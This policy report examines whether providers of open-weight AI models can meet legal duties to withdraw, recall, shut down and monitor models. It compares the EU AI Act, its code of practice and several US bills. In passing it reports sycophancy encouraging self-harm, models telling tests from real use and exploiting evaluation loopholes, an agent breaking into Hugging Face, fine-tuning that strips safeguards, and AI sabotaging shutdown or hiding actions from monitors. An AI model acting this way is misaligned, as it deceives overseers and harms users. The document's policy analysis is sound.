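# Can openly released AI models meet legal duties to withdraw a model and to monitor it after release?

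## What a developer can still control after publishing a model's weights

An AI model of the kind that powers a chatbot consists largely of weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that the developer's computers adjust during training until the model gives useful output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers offer a hosted model, keeping the weights private and letting people use the model only through their own servers or a licensee's. Others release an open-weight model, putting the weights online for anyone to download. Some laws, codes of practice and bills call on the provider of an advanced model (the person or company that places it on the market and carries the legal duties for it) to be able to withdraw the model or shut it down, and to keep monitoring it after release. Once a developer has published the weights, the people who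 download them hold much of the power to do these things.

### Weights, derivatives and the meaning of "open"

To run a model, a computer loads the weights into memory and calculates an output from the user's prompt. The hardware can be an obstacle. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has about 744 billion weights (IlSoftware.it, *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*) and needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), far more than an ordinary laptop has. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that running an earlier large model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, required at least $200,000 worth of specialised chips. Users can rent such machines, however, and some smaller models run on a personal computer. Hardware costs limit who can use a published model, but they don't let the developer decide who uses it.

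People who have the weights can also change them. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples, using far less data and computing power than the original training. They can also merge two models, or compress one by storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Each method produces a new set of weights, called a derivative, which its maker can also share. Many derivatives serve ordinary purposes, such as adapting a model to a language that its developer neglected. But fine-tuning can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Few users need the skill to do this themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight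 AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that one capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run.

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Open-source software has publicly readable code and a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute it with few conditions. Most developers of published models release the weights but not the training data or training code, and some attach restrictive licences. The difference matters to anyone who wants to study or rebuild a model. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which argues for fully open models, notes that an organisation with only the weights can keep using a model and train it further, but cannot rebuild it from a different mixture of data. The difference matters much less for a developer's control after release, because the weights alone are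 enough to run and alter the model.

### One model, first hosted and then published

GLM-5.3 went from access controlled by Z.ai to downloadable weights in about two weeks. Z.ai presented the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. According to Cornelißen, the company said that the model had become better than planned at finding security holes in software, and that it wanted to strengthen its safeguards first. Security partners vetted by Z.ai tested the model in controlled settings, and the company then widened access through an API, which lets other people's software send requests to the model. On 28 August the weights appeared on Hugging Face, a website that stores models for download.

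As long as a model is only hosted, every prompt goes to a server that the developer or its licensee runs. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), this allows the developer to monitor usage, limit how many requests a user can send, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. When the developer changes the weights on the server, every user gets the changed model at once.

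In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of its main chatbot models, and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI had no comparable way to reverse that release.

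A developer that hosts its model has only partial control over it and a partial view of its use. Tse and colleagues observe that a provider sees the traffic to its own service but often knows little about what customers do with the output. Some hosted services also let customers fine-tune the model, and customers have used this to override safeguards. But a developer that discovers such abuse can close the account or remove the feature.

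After a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run copies that the developer doesn't control. What anyone can see or stop depends on where a copy runs. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three places: the user's own hardware, a general cloud service that rents out computers, and a host that runs open-weight models for customers. By default, the developer doesn't see the prompts in any of the three. The table compares them with the developer's own servers.

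| Where the model runs | Who can see the prompts | Who can change the model | Who can refuse a user | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, for everyone |
| A host that runs open-weight models | The host | The host | The host | The host, for its own customers |
| Rented cloud computers | The customer who runs the model | That customer | That customer; the cloud company can close the customer's account | That customer, or the cloud company by ending the rental |
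| The user's own hardware | The user | The user | The user | The user |

Kapoor and colleagues think a developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with hosts, because hosts know which models they are running. This isn't possible when a user runs the model on their own machine, and a user whom a host has refused can download the weights and do that if their hardware can run the model.

An outsider needs little from the original developer to modify a model whose weights are published. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes tests in which researchers at Anthropic, an American competitor of Z.ai, altered the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 so that it refused fewer dangerous requests but still performed most of its normal tasks. Z.ai could have blocked an account that misused its hosted service, but it could not shut off a modified copy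 on someone else's computer.

### What the developer keeps

After publishing a model's weights, the developer still fully controls any service that it runs itself. Z.ai, for example, can refuse a customer of its own API, although the same person may use the weights elsewhere. The developer can also take down its own download page and ask hosts to do the same. It can publish a corrected version with a warning about the old one, but users of the old weights decide whether to switch.

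A developer keeps full control over whether and how it releases future models. *Project Greenhouse* warns organisations that build on open weights that the developer may keep the next version private or release it under stricter terms. A developer worried about misuse can use either option, but neither affects the version already in circulation.

A licence gives the developer a legal claim against people who break its terms. According to IlSoftware.it, the GLM-5.3 licence requires certain companies that sell access to the model to undergo a safety review by Z.ai once their revenue passes a threshold. Such a term can be effective against a large business with a public address and something to lose, but much less so against an anonymous user or one in a country where the developer cannot realistically sue. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's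 open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly prohibited.

The developer can also look for indirect signs of how people use the model. Tse and colleagues suggest examining publicly shared derivatives, studying abuse of comparable hosted models, and exchanging warnings with other companies. They concede that the developer still cannot see most use with these methods. Someone who runs an unmodified copy at home and publishes nothing about it leaves almost no trace.

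### Between hosted and published

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes seven levels of access that developers can choose among. From most closed to most open, they are no use outside the company, access through an app, access through an API, an API that also permits fine-tuning, downloadable weights, weights with data and code under a restrictive licence, and the release of everything without restrictions on use. Developers lose the most control in moving from the fine-tuning API to downloadable weights, because users then hold a copy of the model.

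Researcher access lets outsiders selected by the developer study a model more closely than the public can. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can end this access at any time. In a gated download, applicants must identify themselves or accept terms before they receive the weights. The developer chooses these first recipients but cannot reliably control who gets the weights from them. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, list having to vet each user only once as an advantage for the developer, but add that such agreements often fail to prevent unauthorised use or distribution. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, from March 2023, as evidence that restrictions on who may have the weights are hard to enforce.

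In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and publishes the full weights last or never. Each hosted stage gives the developer a chance to notice unexpected uses, improve the safeguards and reconsider publishing. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 this way, but slow or rare problems could easily escape notice during a restriction of only two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for as long as they use those companies' most capable models for exploiting security flaws.

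Staged deployment seems to be uncommon among open-weight developers. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of 16 prominent open-weight models and model families, ten that work mainly with text and six that generate images or video. None of it mentioned staged deployment as a safety measure. They caution that developers may have taken safety measures without reporting them.

### Why publication is irreversible

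A developer can publish the weights of a hosted model at any time, but it cannot make a published model hosted-only again. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of managing the risks of open weights. It gives developers a reason to wait, because a developer that hosts a model for another month can still publish it afterwards.

Bengio and colleagues write that open-weight releases are irreversible and that "there is no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". This is because a downloaded copy is as good as the original, and its owner can store it offline, pass it directly to other people or upload it to another site. Gipiškis and colleagues note that a developer loses control in the same way when someone steals or leaks the weights of a model it meant to keep private.

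Retraction, the general term for taking a model back, covers several acts. Withdrawal stops further supply of a model. Recall retrieves or disables the copies already supplied. Shutdown stops a model from running, and rollback replaces a released version with an earlier or safer one. The legal meanings of these terms differ from one text to another. A developer who has published a model's weights can still withdraw the model, at least partly, but can no longer recall the copies other people hold, shut them down or make their owners accept a rollback. Bengio and colleagues think withdrawal still has some value because removing a model from sites such as Hugging Face puts a significant barrier in front of many casual malicious users, although motivated people can still find a copy elsewhere.

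### Where the two demands come from

Regulators want retraction and monitoring because tests before release miss some dangers. Testers cannot try every use of a model that can write code, answer questions and operate other software, and some dangers arise only when many people use the model or connect it to other systems. A model can also become more capable after release without any change to its weights, for instance when users find better prompts or give it new tools. Bengio and colleagues add that models have recently been able to tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations more often, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed.

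Both demands were part of the policy debate by 2023. At a US Senate hearing that year on principles for AI regulation, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Senator Richard Blumenthal discussed how to recall dangerous models from the market. In September, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) developed the idea in detail in *Deployment Corrections*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. They borrowed from cybersecurity, where companies prepare for attacks that get past their defences.

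Their plan has four stages. The developer first prepares by deciding which events would trigger a response and who may order it. It then monitors the model's capabilities, behaviour and use. If it finds a danger, it applies a correction, and afterwards it repairs the model, restores the service and reviews what went wrong. The corrections, from mildest to most drastic, are blocking particular users, limiting requests, removing features, prohibiting certain uses and shutting the model down. Monitoring and retraction depend on each other, since a developer that does not watch its model will not know when to correct it.

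O'Brien and colleagues designed their framework for hosted models. They said at the outset that it does not apply to openly released models such as Llama 2, because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable" there. Their first recommendation to developers was to maintain control over access to the model. A law that applies their demands for withdrawal and monitoring to every advanced model, however it is released, therefore covers cases they deliberately excluded.

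Monitoring, like retraction, covers several activities, and publishing the weights affects some more than others. Use monitoring means observing who uses a model and for what, and it is the activity a developer loses most completely. Capability monitoring means retesting the model's capabilities after release. Incident monitoring means recording and reporting harms the model contributed to, and spread monitoring means tracking where copies and derivatives are. The last three don't require the developer to read every user's prompts.

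People who accept that publishing a model's weights is irreversible disagree about what developers should do as a result. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* concludes that developers should not publish the weights of the most capable class of systems. Tse and colleagues, several of whom work for Z.ai, would suspend release only for models that cross specified danger thresholds. For other models, they want risk management that does not depend on the developer's control after release.

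## What the law means by withdrawing, recalling or shutting down a model

A law can require someone to achieve an outcome, or only to take suitable steps towards it. Lawyers in the French tradition call the first a duty of result and the second a duty of effort. A courier has a duty of result to deliver a parcel, while a surgeon normally has a duty of effort to treat a patient with skill and care, without guaranteeing a cure.

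This difference matters for open-weight models because their providers can try to recall every copy but cannot guarantee that they will succeed. They can still fulfil a duty of result that covers only their own servers. None of the main legal texts on retraction uses the two labels, so readers have to infer the type of duty from the verbs in each provision and the copies it covers.

### Withdrawal and recall in the EU AI Act

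The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the only binding law among the texts compared here. Article 3 defines withdrawal as any measure "aiming to prevent" an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. It defines recall as any measure "aiming to achieve" the return to the provider, removal from service or disabling of a system that deployers already have. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes, so the definition of recall does not cover a hobbyist's copy at home.

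Both definitions depend on what a measure aims to do, not on whether it succeeds. The EU adapted them from its general product rules, under which a manufacturer recalls a faulty kettle by trying to get it back, even if some customers never reply. The duty to withdraw or recall is therefore a duty to try, though a token effort may not be enough. Article 20 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to take the "necessary corrective actions" when it has reason to think that the system breaks the Act's rules. The provider must bring the system into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate". Article 3 does not define disabling separately, and the word's ordinary meaning suggests that the system must actually stop working.

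Article 20 has little direct effect on a developer that only publishes weights, because it applies to AI systems, not models. Weights are a model, and they become part of an AI system when someone adds the other components needed to use them, such as an interface. A company that builds a hiring tool on downloaded weights and sells it is normally the provider of that system. It can switch the tool off or replace its model without the original developer's help.

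### The Commission's power over models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate", according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* page. This power covers all general-purpose models, including those outside the Act's systemic-risk class, which is for the most capable ones. The Commission may request measures to reduce a risk only if its evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level, but Article 93 sets no such condition for withdrawal or recall.

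Under Article 101, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93 can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had the power to make these requests since 2 August 2026. Article 93 doesn't require it to publish them, and it is unclear whether it has made any.

Article 93 provides for the recall of a *model*, but Article 3 defines only the recall of an AI *system*. The stronger reading seems to be that the softer definition in Article 3 covers models too, so a provider must try to get a model back but need not succeed. The Act uses the same pair of words in both places, and in product law, where they come from, they have always referred to attempts. One could still argue that the definition doesn't apply to models, and that a provider must actually get the model back. The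 limit on fines also helps a provider that has tried hard to recall a model, because it has neither refused nor been careless in doing so. The Commission might answer that the provider was careless to publish a dangerous model that nobody could take back, but that would be a complaint about the release, not the recall.

The procedure allows such questions to be settled case by case. Before the Commission requests a measure, its AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A provider that has published its weights cannot complete a recall, but it could instead offer steps such as removing its own downloads and warning known users.

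### Recall in the EU's code of practice

Providers of systemic-risk models can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Act presumes that a model is a systemic-risk model if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the duties, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

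Under Measure 4.2, a company that has signed the code may develop, supply or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, the company must take appropriate measures to ensure that they are and will remain acceptable before it proceeds. It must, "as necessary", hold the model back, restrict its supply (for instance by changing the licence), withdraw it or recall it. It must also add safeguards and assess the risks again.

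Measure 4.2 contains both types of duty. The company has some choice about how to retract the model, but the result must be an acceptable level of risk. Suspending the service achieves this for a hosted model but may not for a published one, and Measure 4.2 makes no provision for a company that has tried every option and still not reached that level.

It is safer to settle the matter before publication, and other parts of the code support this. When a company judges whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin for later improvements in the model's capabilities and for people bypassing its safeguards. It must also tell the AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its reasons for going ahead. The code's examples of safeguards include not publishing the weights "initially", so its drafters evidently expected some systemic-risk models to become open-weight eventually.

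Under Commitment 6, on cybersecurity, companies that sign the code agree to protect a model against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release until they publish its weights for download or securely delete them. Protecting weights against theft is pointless once anyone can download them. For the same reason, the commitment exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public.

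Measure 4.2 has no such end point for recall, even though the drafters ended another duty at publication. They may have wanted companies to remain responsible for published models, however difficult that is. Or they may have seen recall as something a company can still attempt after publication, as under Article 3. The phrase "as necessary" fits either view.

### California's "full shutdown"

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a California bill on the most advanced models, in February 2024. Its history shows how much a shutdown duty can depend on a few words about who holds a copy. The bill required developers to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a covered model. This is a duty of result, so a developer that sincerely tried to build the capability but failed would not comply.

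The April 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) defined a full shutdown as the model ceasing to operate, "including all copies and derivative models". This applied to every computer and storage device "within custody, control, or possession of a person", including machines rented from others. The bill defined "person" to include practically any individual or organisation. Read literally, the clause could extend to a stranger's laptop, and a developer that published its model's weights could never have the required ability to carry out a full shutdown. A narrower reading would cover only the machines of the person who had to carry out the shutdown.

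Legislators first tried to fix this in early June. They replaced "a person" with the developer of the original model or a person operating a computing cluster (a large group of linked machines able to train AI). They also excluded models received under a licence that was neither granted at the licensor's discretion nor negotiated separately, such as the standard licence on a public download page. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the change as a clarification, having argued earlier that the bill was never meant to make developers responsible for other people's copies.

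The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, objected that the exclusion was hard to interpret and that developers might still be liable for uses they could not control. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, quotes this complaint and proposes a simpler definition. Under it, a full shutdown would cover training, the model itself and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". The bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so this definition excluded copies that other people had downloaded. The committee added that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that ran the model, and assured open-source users that their downloads would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

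The words "controlled by a developer" still applied only to derivatives, not to the model itself. The version that the California Legislature passed in late August applied them to both. A developer could comply with this clause after publishing its weights, so long as it could stop its own training runs and services and any modified versions under its control. It still had to succeed in shutting down copies, but only those it could reach. The bill did not define "controlled", which might have caused disputes over copies that a business partner ran under contract.

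The bill would have prohibited a developer from making a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty attack. Before publishing the weights, a developer would therefore have had to consider what other people might do with them, but would not have had to disable other people's copies afterwards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no court has interpreted it.

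### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill before the US House of Representatives revives the idea of a mandatory shutdown capability. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

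The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the text dated 13 July that Lieu posted, covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company has duties under the bill if it meets three conditions:

- it operates such a system, or another system that incorporates it;
- it offers the technology to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism";
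- together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from that technology in the previous calendar year.

The bill exempts anyone who runs or supplies the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

The Department of Homeland Security would write rules requiring these companies to keep the technical ability to stop the system from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The bill doesn't define "shut down". It also asks the department to consider a graduated set of responses, much like the set O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023 for hosted models. The mildest is to slow the system down. Another, close to rollback, is to move operations that depend on the system to a backup or to "an earlier version".

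The department could order a company to use these abilities after certain incidents. These include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors, or behaving in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The order must be proportionate to the incident. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the company would carry out the shutdown itself, since the bill gives the government no switch. The company would have to preserve the weights, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions.

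A developer that publishes weights and runs no service of its own is probably outside the bill. Offering a download is not much like providing an interface or a hosted service, because the developer has no part in running the model afterwards. The developer may also not meet the revenue test, since free downloads earn nothing directly.

Many open-weight developers, however, also run a service. A company like Z.ai, which publishes its weights and sells access through an API, would fall within the bill if its model passed the cost and revenue thresholds. It would have to be able to shut down "such technology". Unlike the final SB 1047, the bill has no clause limiting this duty to copies that the company controls. The phrase "of such covered entity", which accompanies the duty to stop a system's output, may supply that limit, but it could also describe the company's model wherever it runs. If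 the department chose the broader meaning, the company would have a duty it could not meet. The words "to the extent practicable" would not excuse it, because they qualify only the duty to notify users. The department would have to consider good-faith efforts when setting a fine, but they would not count as compliance.

The bill could also apply to a company that hosts someone else's open-weight model, because none of the three conditions requires the company to have developed the system. A large cloud business that earned $500 million a year from hosting one expensive published model would have to be able to shut it down for its customers, which it could do.

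These boundaries could change, because the department would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, taking into account "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". It could extend the definitions to developers that only publish weights, or make clear that other people's copies don't count. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January.

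### Federal proposals to block dangerous models

Three broader proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, concentrate on whether a model may be developed or released at all, though none is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise evaluations of advanced AI, and would allow the government to block dangerous models.

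Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the FRONTIER Act had gone to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that the July version would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. Trahan circulated a summary of a revised version on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that its text had not yet appeared.

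The other two date from the first days of December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing regime that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues consider these two the strongest and most comprehensive AI bills so far, and FRONTIER the least prescriptive of the three.

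An order to stop training a model, or a refusal to approve its release, creates a duty of result that any developer can meet, because it concerns the developer's own conduct. This includes a developer that plans to publish the weights, as long as the order or refusal comes before publication. It is unclear how any of the three would treat a model whose weights are already public. Suspending development would stop the next version but would not affect existing copies, and revoking approval after publication could at most end the developer's own distribution.

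### A deleted download page

Suppose a provider finds a serious danger in a model it has published and deletes the model's download page. Thousands of copies remain on other people's computers, and a few can still be downloaded from other websites. Whether the provider has complied with the law depends on the law's wording.

| Provision | Type of duty | Copies covered | Is deleting the page enough? |
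|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, withdrawal under Article 93 | Effort | Copies still on offer | Probably, if the provider also acts against other sources |
| AI Act, recall under Article 93 | Effort, on the stronger reading | Copies already supplied | No |
| AI Act, Article 20 | Effort, except perhaps for disabling | High-risk systems only | Only if withdrawal is the appropriate correction |
| Code of practice, Measure 4.2 | Effort in retracting, result in reaching acceptable risk | Any that affect the risk | Only if the remaining risk is acceptable |
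| Code of practice, Commitment 6 | Ended when the provider published the weights | None | Nothing left to comply with |
| SB 1047, April 2024 | Result | Arguably every copy | No |
| SB 1047, as passed | Result | Copies the developer controls | No, but only because its own copies must stop too |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Result | Unclear for a company with a hosted service; a developer that only publishes weights is probably exempt | No, if the company is covered and receives a shutdown order |
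| FRONTIER (July version) and MONITOR | Result | The developer's own development or release | Depends on the order |

The provider has partly done what withdrawal requires under the AI Act. The Commission could reasonably expect it to remove any other official downloads and to ask the remaining websites to take down their copies. If a website refused, the provider would still have taken a measure aiming to prevent further supply.

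For a recall, the provider would also have to try to reach people who already hold copies, for example by publishing a warning and writing to the business users it knows of to ask them to stop using the model. Where the licence allows it, the provider could end recipients' right to use the weights. If the duty is read as requiring only effort, the provider could comply even if most recipients ignored it. A provider that had required people to register before downloading would have their addresses, so the Commission could expect more of it than of one that had allowed anonymous downloads.

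Deleting a model's download page does little to satisfy the shutdown texts, because it does not stop the model from running anywhere, including on the provider's own servers. Under SB 1047 as passed, the provider would have complied with a shutdown once it had switched off its own services and the derivatives it controlled, however many copies remained elsewhere. The same steps would satisfy the Kill Switch Act if "such technology" means only the company's own service. If the phrase also covers downloaded copies, the company would remain in breach for as long as anyone kept running one.

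## What the law means by monitoring a model after release

Suppose someone uses an open-weight model to write malware that shuts down a hospital's computers. Use monitoring would mean seeing the prompts that produced the malware. Capability monitoring would mean testing whether the model has become better at writing malware, perhaps because people have connected it to new tools. Incident monitoring would mean recording the attack and the model's role in it. Spread monitoring would mean finding out where the attacker's copy came from and how many similar copies are circulating.

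Legal texts rarely separate these activities. The EU AI Act and its code of practice use the broad term "post-market monitoring". Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, focus on reporting incidents. China's main guidance on the subject is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity.

| Text | Main kinds of monitoring | Who should do it |
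|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Capability and incident | Providers of systemic-risk models |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Use and capability, for a finished system | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Code of practice, Measure 3.5 | Capability and use, with a little spread | Companies that have signed the code |
| Code of practice, Commitment 9 | Incident | Companies that have signed the code |
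| SB 53 | Incident | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| RAISE Act | Incident | Much the same developers as SB 53 |
| Framework 3.0 | Capability and incident | Companies that develop or run AI, as guidance |

None of the EU or US provisions makes spread monitoring a duty of its own.

### Article 55 and the limits of the open-source exemption

Article 55 of the AI Act places four duties on the provider of a systemic-risk model. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, protect the model against cyberattack, and track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. Under Article 3, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible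 disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

A provider has to assess risks that stem from the "use" of its model, so it needs some idea of what people do with it, but none of this obliges it to watch individual users. It can learn how people use the model from research and public reports as well as from its own logs.

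Article 55 does not exempt open-weight models. The Act excuses free and open-source models from some paperwork, such as keeping technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. But the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that this exception covers only models without systemic risk.

The Act also applies to models released before August 2025, but their providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and reported training it with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Meta can still test the model and collect incident reports, but by the deadline people will have been downloading and altering it for three years.

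### Article 72 and finished systems

Article 72 covers high-risk AI systems, such as the hiring tool in the previous section. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, and use it to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The provider also needs a written monitoring plan, and the monitoring should be in proportion to the risks.

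This comes closer to use monitoring than anything in Article 55, but the Act doesn't assume that the provider runs the system, and the data may come from deployers or other sources. Under Article 26, deployers have to monitor the system themselves, inform the provider of risks, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. An employer that uses the hiring tool therefore holds much of the data, and the tool's provider has to arrange to get what it needs.

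As under Article 20, the duty normally falls on the company that builds the tool, not on the developer whose weights it uses. Giving the tool away doesn't remove the duty, because the Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover high-risk systems. But it does make the duty harder to perform, because a provider that offers anonymous downloads may not know who its deployers are, while one with paying customers can require data-sharing in its contracts.

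### Measure 3.5 of the code of practice

The code of practice turns Article 55 into more detailed commitments. Its main provision on monitoring is Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies that haven't signed the code must show that they comply with Article 55 in some other way.

Measure 3.5 requires "appropriate" monitoring, mainly to find out whether a systemic risk has become unacceptable and whether the company must update the model report it gave the AI Office. The company must also use its best efforts to gather information that helps predict when its future models will reach higher levels of risk. This is a duty of effort, in the terms of the previous section. The company must gather information on the model's capabilities, tendencies and effects, and on what its tools and surroundings allow it to do. If the company offers products built on the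 model, it must monitor the model in those products too.

The code lists eleven example methods. A company must take them into account but doesn't have to use every one.

| Method | Does it need the provider's own servers? | What it mainly reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting feedback from users | No, though a hosted service makes it easier | Use and harms |
| Reporting channels, including anonymous ones | No | Incidents |
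| Forms for reporting incidents | No | Incidents |
| Bug bounties, which reward people for finding flaws | No | Capabilities and weak safeguards |
| Community evaluations and public leaderboards | No | Capabilities |
| Frequent talks with affected groups | No | Harms |
| Watching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media | No | Use and spread |
| Supporting outside research | No | Capabilities and effects |
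| Logging and analysing inputs and outputs while protecting privacy | Yes | Use |
| Collecting information on breaches of the model's use restrictions | Partly; logs reveal breaches, but so do public reports | Use and incidents |
| Monitoring relevant features that outsiders cannot see | Yes | Tendencies and capabilities |

For models whose weights are not available for download, the code gives a hidden chain of thought as an example of a feature that outsiders cannot see. A chain of thought is the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can read its chain of thought, so the provider has nothing hidden to monitor.

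A provider of an open-weight model can thus use nine of the eleven methods at least in part, but Measure 3.5 is harder to meet than that count suggests. Most of the nine depend on people volunteering information, which the person who wrote the hospital malware will not do. Logging is the only method on the list that records ordinary use without anyone reporting it, and a provider can log only the traffic that reaches its own servers. A company that sells access to its open-weight model can log a sample of use this way, but the sample is probably skewed, since people with something to hide have good reason to run the model elsewhere.

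The code defines post-market monitoring as lasting until the model's "retirement" from being made available on the market. This is sensible for a hosted model, because monitoring stops when use stops. But the provider of an open-weight model might argue that deleting its download page ends its duty under Measure 3.5, even while thousands of copies keep running. The Commission could reply that the model is still on the market as long as other websites supply it. The Commission has a better argument that the duty to track serious incidents continues, because that duty is a separate commitment and applies along the "entire model lifecycle".

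### Access for independent evaluators

Measure 3.5 also requires companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model after release. The evaluators should get the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought if it has them, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. That last version is often a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse dangerous ones. Testing it shows what the model could do for a user who got past the safeguards.

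The code lists several ways to provide access, including through an API, on the company's own hardware and by publishing the weights. An open-weight provider can therefore meet much of this duty by releasing the weights. Evaluators who have them can read the model's chains of thought, fine-tune it and test it for as long as they like. They also have less need for the protections the code gives people who test a hosted model. For example, the code forbids companies from training on evaluators' tests without permission, and normally from delaying publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

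Publishing the weights may not give evaluators all the access they need. If the developer has an unpublished helpful-only version, it must give them access to that too. Evaluators could try to make their own by fine-tuning the public version, but the result might be less capable than the developer's. Some evaluators may also lack the hardware. Although the download is free, a university group without suitable machines cannot run a model that needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory. The code accepts publication as a form of access only "as appropriate", and the AI Office could reasonably ask a large company to lend such a group computing power.

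### The waiver for "similarly safe or safer" models

A company need not provide this access for a given systemic risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must have been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, or have passed a full risk assessment that the company has reported to the AI Office. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

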